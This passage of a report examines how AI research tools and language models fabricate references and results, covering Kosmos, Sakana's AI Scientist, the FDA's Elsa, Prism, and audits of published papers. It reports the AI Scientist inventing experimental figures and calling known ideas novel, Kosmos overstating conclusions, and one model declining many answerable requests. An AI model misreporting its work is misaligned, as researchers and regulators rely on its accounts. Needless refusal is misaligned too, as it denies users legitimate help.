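Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the scientific literature, or a synthesis that interprets the two together. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature, and marked it supported or refuted.

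The technical report gives the total and the percentages. The counts in this table are whole numbers that fit them:

| Origin of the statement | Statements | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The evaluators did not see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited. This was a reasonable way to check whether a statement was true, because they could not simply trust the system's sources, but it did not test the citations. If Kosmos credited a real finding to the wrong paper, an evaluator who confirmed the finding elsewhere would mark the statement as supported. An evaluator might also mark a statement as refuted when Kosmos had accurately repeated an error from the paper it cited.

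The 82.1% for literature statements is therefore not the share of correct references, and the remaining 17.9% is not a fabrication rate. Each of the five literature statements that failed could have rested on a misread paper, a disputed finding or, less likely given the design, a nonexistent paper.

The sample is also small. With 23 successes out of 28, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 92%. That interval assumes the statements were sampled randomly and independently, but they came from three reports that the developer chose. When evaluators first answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it or added information and asked again, which doesn't happen for an ordinary reader of a Kosmos report.

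Still, Edison disclosed more than the other three developers did. It reported reliability separately for each kind of statement and showed that Kosmos was much less reliable at interpreting results than at reporting an analysis or a paper, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Mitchener and colleagues attribute this partly to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and they report that evaluators found Kosmos's claims too strong.

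In one example from Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos drew a conclusion that its data could not support. They gave it measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. Kosmos found that certain building blocks of nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) fell while the finished nucleotides rose, which suggested that the cells were recycling old material. It then looked for a correlation between the nucleotides and the ingredients cells use to make them from scratch, found no strong correlation, and ruled out new production. But as Mitchener and colleagues point out, the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were making it.

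The citation for that conclusion leads to a real notebook with a real calculation in it, so checking that the source exists would not catch the error. The error is the same as citing a paper that does not support the claim, except that the source is an analysis.

Edison advertised Kosmos mainly on the time it saves. Academic groups who worked with the company estimated that a full run did the equivalent of 6.14 months of their own research. The company separately calculated that a run equaled about 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work, by allowing 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses. It did not subtract the time a scientist needs to check the output.

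Kosmos reports link to their sources, so readers can check the claims, but this could take a while. Each discovery comes with about 25 claims. If 79.4% of them are accurate, about five are wrong, and nothing marks which five. The technical report acknowledges that experts need a lot of time to pick out the valuable discoveries and that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

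Edison has since published further tests. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* lists BixBench3, a set of computational biology tasks on the scale of a whole study, with results for 20 models as of October 2026, and LABBench2, which covers scientific research tasks more generally. Both are meant to measure what AI systems can do, so a high score on either would not show a Kosmos user how many references in a report are fabricated, erroneous or unsupported.

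### An outside test of the AI Scientist

Sakana made the AI Scientist's code public, so outside researchers could run it. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it with GPT-4o as the language model for their paper *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They knew of no earlier independent assessment that was both comprehensive and based on running the system, and they noted that the most enthusiastic reviewers had relied on Sakana's own information.

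Sakana had promised a program that could carry out the whole research process without human intervention "except for initial preparation". Beel's team chose a narrow subject, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). To prepare, they had to write a working experiment in a special format, describe the research goal and supply two starting ideas. Setting up the program took about five hours, and the experiment template took another 15.

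The AI Scientist generated ten more ideas and labelled all twelve novel, including the two starting ideas, which the team knew were not. One of the ten was to train a model on very small batches of data, which is an established technique. The program failed to identify it as such, even though it had a search index available. Beel and colleagues blame its reliance on matching keywords without comparing the ideas more deeply.

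Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven produced manuscripts, and their references were poor:

- The manuscripts had between two and nine references each, with a median of five.
- Only five of the 34 references in total dated from 2020 or later.
- The sections on earlier research were weak in all seven manuscripts and often cited irrelevant papers.
- One manuscript was about "e-fold cross-validation", a way of testing a model with less computation, but it cited none of the existing papers on the method. Semantic Scholar had them under exactly that name.

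Beel and colleagues describe the number, age and relevance of the references, but they do not report how many were fabricated. Searching for all 34 titles would have taken about half an hour. Even if none had been fabricated, the data would still have been compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 8% of references at the 95% confidence level.

A low fabrication rate would not have indicated much about quality here either. The manuscripts often cited foundational works such as the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Niimi's results on heavily cited papers suggest that a short list of famous works is among the least likely to contain fabricated references, but such a list can still omit every paper the reader needs.

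The more serious fabrications were in the results. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or hallucinated numbers. The program's plan for the e-fold experiment included four settings, but it left the setting at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. Another manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-saving partly because training time had dropped from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up. No reference checker would find these errors, because they don't involve the cited literature.

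Sakana's system also included an automated reviewer. It correctly recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but identified none of their most serious faults. It reads only the text extracted from a PDF and cannot interpret figures or tables. The team also gave it ten papers by human authors, five of which had been accepted at conferences. It recommended accepting only one, which human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are too few to measure its accuracy, but the results do not support the claim that it is close to human accuracy.

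The evaluation covers one subject, one small dataset and one language model, so it cannot give a general error rate for the AI Scientist. It shows that an outside team can compare a developer's claims with the product when the code is public. Beel and colleagues thought a reputable journal would reject the papers, but that they might pass as undergraduate coursework if the instructor did not look closely. The batch cost $42 in model fees, or $6 per manuscript, and the team was impressed that a machine could produce complete papers so cheaply. They expected later versions to overcome many of the faults.

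### Reports from inside the FDA

Nobody outside the FDA could run a similar test on Elsa. The public knows about its errors mainly from six current and former officials who spoke anonymously to CNN in July 2025. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three of them said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real research. One said that Elsa "hallucinates confidently" and that anything staff did not have time to double-check was unreliable.

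These are two separate complaints. An invented study is a fabricated reference, or at least the start of one, while misrepresenting a real study is closer to an unsupported citation, which a busy reviewer is less likely to catch.

Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and said that Elsa was no different from many other models in this respect, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Anonymous sources can have grievances, and former employees may not have used the latest version, but the staff accounts and Walsh's answer together make it very likely that Elsa produced fabricated references in ordinary work.

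The staff accounts do not show how often the tool made errors. Staff could only describe errors that somebody had caught, and they had no reason to count the correct answers. In the FDA's launch statement, Commissioner Marty Makary had called the pilot with scientific reviewers "very successful". That could be true even if the tool was bad at references, because a reviewer who used it to shorten a long document or write a few lines of code may have been satisfied.

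Walsh's comparison of Elsa with other models resembles the argument some people at Meta made about ChatGPT, that Galactica's fault was a common one. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Elsa is unusually bad. It is less reassuring about whether Elsa suits its job, because its users, unlike most chatbot users, may be helping to decide whether a drug is safe.

The FDA responded by continuing to develop the tool. In a further statement, it announced the launch of Elsa 4.0 for all its staff. It also merged more than 40 data sources and systems into a single platform. If Elsa can read from that platform, it may give better answers about drug applications, but not necessarily about published studies, where staff had reported fabrications.

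### Who has to check the references

At a press demonstration before OpenAI released Prism, someone asked Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president for science, whether ChatGPT might generate fake citations. Weil replied that nothing in the product "absolves the scientist of the responsibility to verify that their references are correct", though it could speed up the process.

This statement is more careful than Yann LeCun's 2022 promise that Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references. It also agrees with the usual rule in science that authors are responsible for everything they submit. The preprint server arXiv has since backed that rule with a one-year ban for authors who did not check a model's output, and a hallucinated reference can count as proof, as DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) recounts from press reports.

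Prism automates the writing of the bibliography but leaves the checking to the user, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure that would help the user decide how much to check. A scientist who knew that one reference in a thousand was fabricated might reasonably check only the important ones, but would have to check them all if the rate were one in ten.

A factuality score for GPT-5.2 alone would not fill this gap, because Prism adds a search function and access to the user's manuscript, and both can change which references the model writes. The same is true of the AI Scientist, which could run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Meta. A system card describes a model under particular test conditions, so the developer of a science tool has to test the finished tool as well.

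Critics of Prism mostly worried instead that it would make papers too easy to produce. Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, used it to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment that had never taken place. "Clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier," Wimmer wrote in a post quoted in a *Nature* report, which DSHR's Blog excerpts.

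Wimmer deliberately misused the tool to make a point, much as Galactica's users did when they asked for an article on eating crushed glass. The demonstration shows that Prism made it very quick to fake a paper, but not how many false references an honest user would get.

The two problems are connected, however. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, told *Nature* that reading the abstract or skimming the text is often not enough to tell AI-written papers from real ones. Moderators used to judge a submission partly by how well it dealt with earlier research, but they can no longer rely on that. A tool that produced perfect references would make this worse in one respect, because a sound reference list would no longer be a sign that a person had read the literature.

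DSHR's Blog compares the situation to an attack that overwhelms a website with requests. Such attacks succeed when sending a request takes less effort than answering it, and a paper that takes a minute to generate can take hours to review. On this view, making users responsible is not enough, because people who did not use the tool often do most of the checking. Weil told reporters that OpenAI was aware of concerns of this kind, and that it was better to build AI into scientists' normal work, where they remain accountable, than to keep it at a distance or let it operate unseen.

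### Criticism without withdrawal

None of the four developers is known to have withdrawn its tool because of fabricated references. The FDA upgraded Elsa, and Edison still described Kosmos as one of its agents when it updated its benchmarks in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported in April that Weil was leaving OpenAI as the company reorganised its products, but did not link the departure to complaints about Prism.

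Sakana could not have fully withdrawn the AI Scientist. By February 2025, users had made more than 1,300 copies of the code on GitHub, where Sakana had published it. The program needs a language model to run, and those it supported included Meta's Llama 3.1, which has open weights. Some copies could therefore have kept working even if companies such as OpenAI had cut off access to the models on their own servers.

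The different outcomes do not prove that the later tools invented fewer references than Galactica. Nobody has published a fabrication rate for Galactica's demo, Elsa or Prism, and Edison's accuracy figure measures something else. Elsa is the clearest case of a developer acknowledging the same fault and keeping the tool in use. But Elsa was out of public view, so the public could not post screenshots of its errors. The agency also gave it to staff as a general office assistant, whereas Meta had advertised Galactica as a way into all scientific knowledge.

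By 2025, most people who used a language model had heard that it could make things up, and Walsh could describe the fault as normal. That probably made developers less likely to withdraw a tool over invented references, and it also gave them less reason to measure how often their tools invented them.

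## Experiments that ask models for references

Developers seldom publish a fabrication rate for their tools, so most measurements come from outside researchers. They ask a model for references, look up each one and count how many do not exist.

These experiments ask a model for a short literature review with a bibliography, a list of papers on a topic, or the one reference missing from a passage. In most of them the model cannot search, so it answers from memory. Some researchers check the references by hand, which takes so long that they usually stop at a few hundred. Others write a program that looks up each title in indexes such as Crossref, where publishers register their DOIs, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. The program then scores how closely the best match resembles the reference. It can check tens of thousands of references, but its designer has to decide how close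 a match must be for a reference to count as real, and that decision can change the result by a factor of two or three.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which ran the free and paid versions of ChatGPT in 2023. Each model wrote short papers on 42 subjects typical of first-year university courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources, and the models listed 636 works in total. Walters and Wilder searched for each work in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and other sources. If they couldn't find a work, they browsed the journal issue that should have contained it.

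"Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT" reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 references were fabricated, against 18% of GPT-4's 414. GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books, and even GPT-4 fabricated 70% of its 23 book chapters. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, mostly in years, volumes and page numbers. One paper written by GPT-3.5 included a warning that its bibliography entries were only samples and did not represent actual sources.

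These were broad, popular subjects, so the models had plenty of well-known works to name. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet stated criteria. Chelli's team gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the criteria from 11 such reviews of trials on the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons. The models returned 362 references. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.3% for Bard.

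Bard seemed to produce variations on one invented title. Four of the five invented titles that the team printed as an example began with the same nine words. The real references were also of little use for the task, since only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references appeared in the reviews it was supposed to reproduce, and none of Bard's 104 did.

Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of three details (title, first author and year) were wrong. A reference to a real paper with the wrong first author and year would therefore count as hallucinated, although it is only erroneous. They also tried two versions of each prompt and kept the one that returned more references, which may have favoured padded answers.

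In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, which many researchers were using by then, fabricates more citations on less familiar subjects. They chose three mental disorders: major depression, which is widely known and heavily studied; binge eating disorder, which is less so; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, which is the least known and studied of the three. For each disorder, they asked GPT-4o for a general review and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references.

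GPT-4o produced 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The fabrication rate was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This pattern fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 reproduced heavily cited papers best.

The evidence on narrower requests is less clear. For binge eating disorder, 46% of the references in the specialised review were fabricated, compared with 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher rate, at 32% compared with 24%. Linardon's team ran each of the six requests only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also treated the 176 references as independent in their statistical tests, although references in the same answer share a topic and a run. Even so, the gap between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously.

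GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A reader who followed one of these links without comparing the titles would miss the fabrication.

### An audit of ten commercial models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by M.Z. Naser of Clemson University, reports a much larger experiment with ten models from six developers. Naser drew up 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. For each topic, Naser asked the models three times for the most important papers and three times for the most significant advances since 2020. In other requests, Naser asked them to choose five papers from a list of real ones or to explain the topic without citing anything.

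The answers contained 69,557 references. A program compared each with records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and gave it a score out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser's main results count everything below 80 as hallucinated. A second set of results lowers the threshold to 65:

| Model | Counted as hallucinated below 80 | Counted as hallucinated below 65 |
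|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The second column of figures is probably closer to a true fabrication rate. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. References in that band make up 58.3% of the main count, so most of the references counted as hallucinated are real works with wrong details. Only 6.0% of the references scoring below 80 bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. Even the lower threshold catches some references to real works, because an entry with a real paper's exact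 title but the wrong authors and year would score 60.

However, the hallucination rate across the whole dataset under the stricter rule was 41.7%, lower than the rates when models were asked for recent advances (74.1%) or foundational papers (55.0%). Unless one of these figures is a misprint, the total must include other references, most likely from the requests that supplied a list of real papers. In that case, the table's rates understate how often the models fabricate references from memory.

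The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. Every model did worse on recent work than on foundational work, which makes sense because newer papers have had less time to be mentioned in training text. Under the stricter threshold, hallucination rates ranged from 26.6% in language technology and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Under either threshold, the newer model hallucinated less for OpenAI (GPT-5-mini versus GPT-4o-mini) but more for Anthropic (Haiku 4.5 versus Haiku 3.5).

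References that a model repeated were more likely to match real works. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of its three runs, the program matched it to a real work 88.9% of the time, against 28.6% for references that appeared only once. Similarly, the match rate was 95.6% for titles given by three or more models and 16.5% for titles given by only one. A model tends to repeat a well-documented paper, while an invented reference is less likely to recur because it depends on chance choices of words. But if these figures include the requests that supplied a list of papers, they exaggerate the effect, because models choosing from the same real papers would often agree and would nearly always be right.

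Naser also found no references in the 3,030 answers to requests for an explanation without citations, and concluded that models fabricate references only because users ask them to cite. But the instructions for those requests explicitly told the models not to cite papers or authors, so the result shows that the models followed the instructions. It does not establish how often they would include a false reference if the user had not mentioned citations.

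### Results from 2026

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. The models came from eight developers and none could search. The researchers looked for each title in four indexes and reviewed possible matches by hand. They counted a reference as *verifiable* if the title was real and at least one identifier led to that paper. They counted refusals separately.

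Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. That average depends heavily on which models the team included. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated references in 98.4% of its responses, while the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3% of theirs. The passages may also have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that the team had found in print, so perhaps no real paper supported the sentence.

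A fabrication rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated in 13.0% of responses. Per hundred requests, Opus 4.8 gave about three fewer fabricated references than Sonnet 4.5, but also over 45 fewer real ones. Declining is better than fabricating, but Opus 4.8 seems to have declined many requests that a model could have answered.

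References with real titles often had the wrong authors. The author list was correct in only 51.7% of the verifiable references that named individual authors, and the most common mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%.

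In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) tested whether more computation before an answer makes references more verifiable. Between July and September 2026, they gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 papers in leading journals and asked for 20 relevant references for each paper, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The model had no search tool.

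| Result of the lookup | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | 12.4% | 6.8% |

Some of the unresolved references may exist. Even if every reference outside the verified group were fabricated, the fabrication rate at high effort would be about 15%. The improvement appeared in every field, but Mobini and colleagues point out that it may have come partly from a shift towards famous papers, which are easier to find in an index. It therefore does not prove that the model had learned to check its own references.

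These tests of scientific references stop at models from the first half of 2026, but newer models have been tested on legal citations. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai law test, includes a setting in which models cite statute sections from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of theirs, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%.

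This result is remarkable for models without search, but it may not carry over to scientific papers. A legal code is a small, closed collection with numbered sections. If a law has 200 sections, any number from 1 to 200 refers to a real one, so a wrong guess can easily match a section that exists. Most of the fabrications in *NitiBench+* were of whole laws. With scientific papers, almost any error in a title produces one that nobody has used. Still, the figures show that models answering from memory need not fabricate often when the material is limited and well documented.

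### Why published rates differ so much

Zhao and colleagues report that fabrication rates in experiments from 2023 to 2025 ranged from 19.9% (Linardon, GPT-4o on mental health) to 91.4% (Chelli, Bard on shoulder trials). These two experiments differ in model, year, subject, task and definition, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of them. Rates can also fall outside this range. Walters and Wilder had already measured 18% for GPT-4, and *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) in answers about orthopaedic guidelines.

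Comparisons within a single study are a better guide to the causes. The choice of model alone can account for nearly the whole range. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They counted each of the 375,440 references as invalid unless its title was more than 90% similar to a real one. The rate of invalid references ranged from 14.23% to 94.93% across the models. Few of these can be false alarms, since only 0.4% of references from real papers failed the same test. Newer and larger models usually do better, as GPT-4 did against GPT-3.5, but Haiku 4.5 is an exception.

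In Mobini's experiment at low effort, the share of verified references also varied by field, from 53.3% in the weakest to 85.6% in the strongest, with the same model and prompt. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about little-cited papers and about papers the researchers had made up. The models struggled with the little-cited papers but more often declined to answer about the made-up ones. Fan's team suspects that models guess about an obscure paper because they have seen a little about it in training, whereas they have seen nothing about an invented one. If so, models may be least reliable on the specialised literature for which scientists most need help.

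The wording of the prompt also affects how often models give invalid references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic documents. They found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements, but more unsupported claims when it set none.

Asking for a longer list seems to have a similar effect. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covers four topics in cardiology. No tool fabricated a reference when asked for up to ten. With longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17% of its total, all after the eleventh place in a list. Nine of the ten concerned a single emerging topic, so the effects of length and novelty are hard to separate, but a model that must list 22 papers is more likely to run out of familiar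 ones than a model that must list ten. Many experiments set a minimum or an exact number, which raises the fabrication rate compared with a request that lets the model stop.

Fan's team tested the same models with and without search, requiring citations for every factual claim and using a language model to check the sources. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Search helped less with the content, and even with it on, the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's.

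*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that every chat tool it compared fabricated references except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine. The tools that fabricated references included Perplexity, which searches the web for its answers.

Finally, researchers count different things under the same name. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, make this easy to see because they report fabricated and erroneous references separately. In March 2026 they asked three models, with search off, for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, which treats life-threatening brain injuries and illnesses. The prompt told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written which reference, then checked all 300. Each model supplied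 100 references, so the counts below are also percentages:

| Model | Fabricated | Erroneous | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| Grok-4 | 50 | 23 | 73 |
| All 300 references | 85 (28.3%) | 80 (26.7%) | 165 (55.0%) |

Seifi and Seyfi call the 55.0% the hallucination rate and the 28.3% the fabrication rate. Quoting the first figure as the share of nonexistent papers would nearly double the actual share. The definition also affects how the models compare. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 have almost the same overall error rate, but Grok-4 fabricated nearly twice as many references, while most of GPT-5.3's errors were in references to papers that a reader could still find.

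*AI in conjunctivitis research* uses an even broader definition. Its formula for the hallucination rate combines fake and inaccurate references, and the researchers who applied it also flagged irrelevant ones, so a real, correctly cited paper could raise the rate if it was off topic.

### From a model's answer to a published paper

All these experiments evaluate only the model's answer. In ordinary use, an author reads the list, may look up some of the papers and can drop those that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues argue that the fabrication rates in the experiments are therefore likely to be an upper bound on the rate in the literature.

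Fabrication rates can also be higher in experiments than in published papers because the denominators differ. An experiment divides fabricated references by the references a model supplied, but a real paper also contains references that the author already knew. Suppose a model supplies a tenth of a paper's references and fabricates 20% of those. If the author checks nothing, 2% of the paper's references will be fabricated. If the author catches three in four of the fabrications, the figure drops to 0.5%.

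The bound is loose, because someone who asks a weak model for 40 recent papers on an obscure topic and pastes in the answer could exceed most of the rates above. The experiments also do not cover every way that models affect a reference list. For example, they test requests for new references, so they do not show whether a model asked to tidy an existing bibliography would corrupt correct entries.

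Most of the studies also provide little evidence about unsupported citations. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages, noting that this would need expert reviewers because several papers may support the same claim. Walters and Wilder judged every work in their sample to be at least broadly relevant to its topic, a much weaker standard than supporting a particular sentence.

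The results also go out of date quickly. Seifi and Seyfi published their March test in August 2026, and the model Mobini and colleagues queried until September was an April version. The 55% figure for GPT-3.5 applies to a product from 2023, not to language models in general. The near-zero rates in *NitiBench+* don't generalize either, since they come from a few leading models and many people still use smaller or older ones.

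## Counts of fabricated references in published papers

Two audits, each of about 2.5 million papers, came out in May 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that four large collections of papers gained almost 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of biomedical papers. (Topaz also led the test of 26 models in the previous section.) Both teams found a steep rise after language models became popular, but their monthly figures for biomedical papers differ by a factor of about 24.

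### The excess over the rate before 2023

Zhao's team measured the share of references it could not match to a real work each month, and treated the increase over the earlier rate as hallucination. It did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. If 1% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, the method would count 0.4% of the 2025 references as hallucinated by language models.

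The matching had four steps:

1. The team searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. It used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were probably not academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. It extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. It looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

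The last rule lowers the count, because a fabricated reference that several authors have copied will pass as real.

| Collection | Papers checked | References checked | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
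| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team checked a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, and scaled up the result to get 8,140 hallucinated references for the whole archive. The sample would have contained about 800 that month. The scaled-up figure makes up nearly two thirds of the August total of 12,738, so the headline estimate depends heavily on this sample.

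SSRN's rate, the highest in the table, may come from an incomplete month. Dividing 767 by 1.91% gives about 40,000 references for August, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average if its data cover the same years as arXiv's.

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the year by assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. That averages 12,244 a month, slightly below the August figure, so the assumption was not excessive. The estimate counts every appearance of a fabricated reference, so one in a bioRxiv preprint counts again if the journal version is in PubMed Central, though bioRxiv contributes too few for this to matter much.

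### Who cites hallucinated references and who gets the credit

The data indicate that the increase came from many papers, not just a few very bad ones. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose more, by 2 points.

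Zhao's team could not say which unmatched references were fabricated, so to study their authors it gave each one a probability. In a month when the unmatched rate was double the old rate, for example, an unmatched reference would have a 50% chance of being a hallucination (*p*) and a 50% chance of being an ordinary matching failure (*q*). The team then fitted this equation:

*y* = *α* + *γ* + *δ* + *βp* + *θq* + *ε*

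Here *y* is a trait such as the number of papers the citing paper's last author had published by 2022, *α* is a constant, *γ* and *δ* adjust for field and month, and *ε* is the error. Both *p* and *q* are zero for matched references, so *β* estimates how papers that cite hallucinated works differ from comparable papers.

Papers with fabricated references had last authors with fewer earlier papers: 62.1% fewer on arXiv, 62.6% fewer on bioRxiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN, but only 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references. An inexperienced author is less likely to notice that a cited paper in the field does not exist, and a small team has fewer people to check the references.

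By 2025 these authors had largely caught up with the others in how much they published. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models now let inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. That may be right, but the catch-up alone is weak evidence for it, because early-career researchers usually publish more over time, with or without a model.

Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match a known researcher. The researchers they did match had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the people credited in real references from the same month and field. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1's recall was best for heavily cited papers. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in hallucinated references.

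The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. Zhao's team suspects that models recommended many of them. If so, the effect on scientific credit is much larger than the hallucinated references alone would suggest. Newcomers may also cite famous researchers because they know their names, and the comparison with similar papers does not fully rule this out.

### Checking biomedical references one by one

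Topaz's team looked for individual fabricated references in 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references. The team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier and retrieved the record for each identifier. Software flagged a reference if the record described a different paper from the one cited.

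Most mismatches have causes other than fabrication. The team first removed those caused by faulty text extraction, then had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku discard references that looked like loose versions of real titles. For instance, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" probably refers to a real paper with a longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. Finally, the team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

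Three reviewers then judged 500 entries without seeing the system's results. The system's precision was 91%, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged as fabricated are false alarms. The test did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

The 4,046 references came from 2,810 papers. Topaz and colleagues report the trend both in affected papers and in fabricated references, which are easy to confuse because both can be expressed per 10,000 papers:

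| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The often-repeated twelvefold figure is the rise in fabricated references between 2023 and the end of 2025. The number of papers containing them had risen about tenfold by early 2026.

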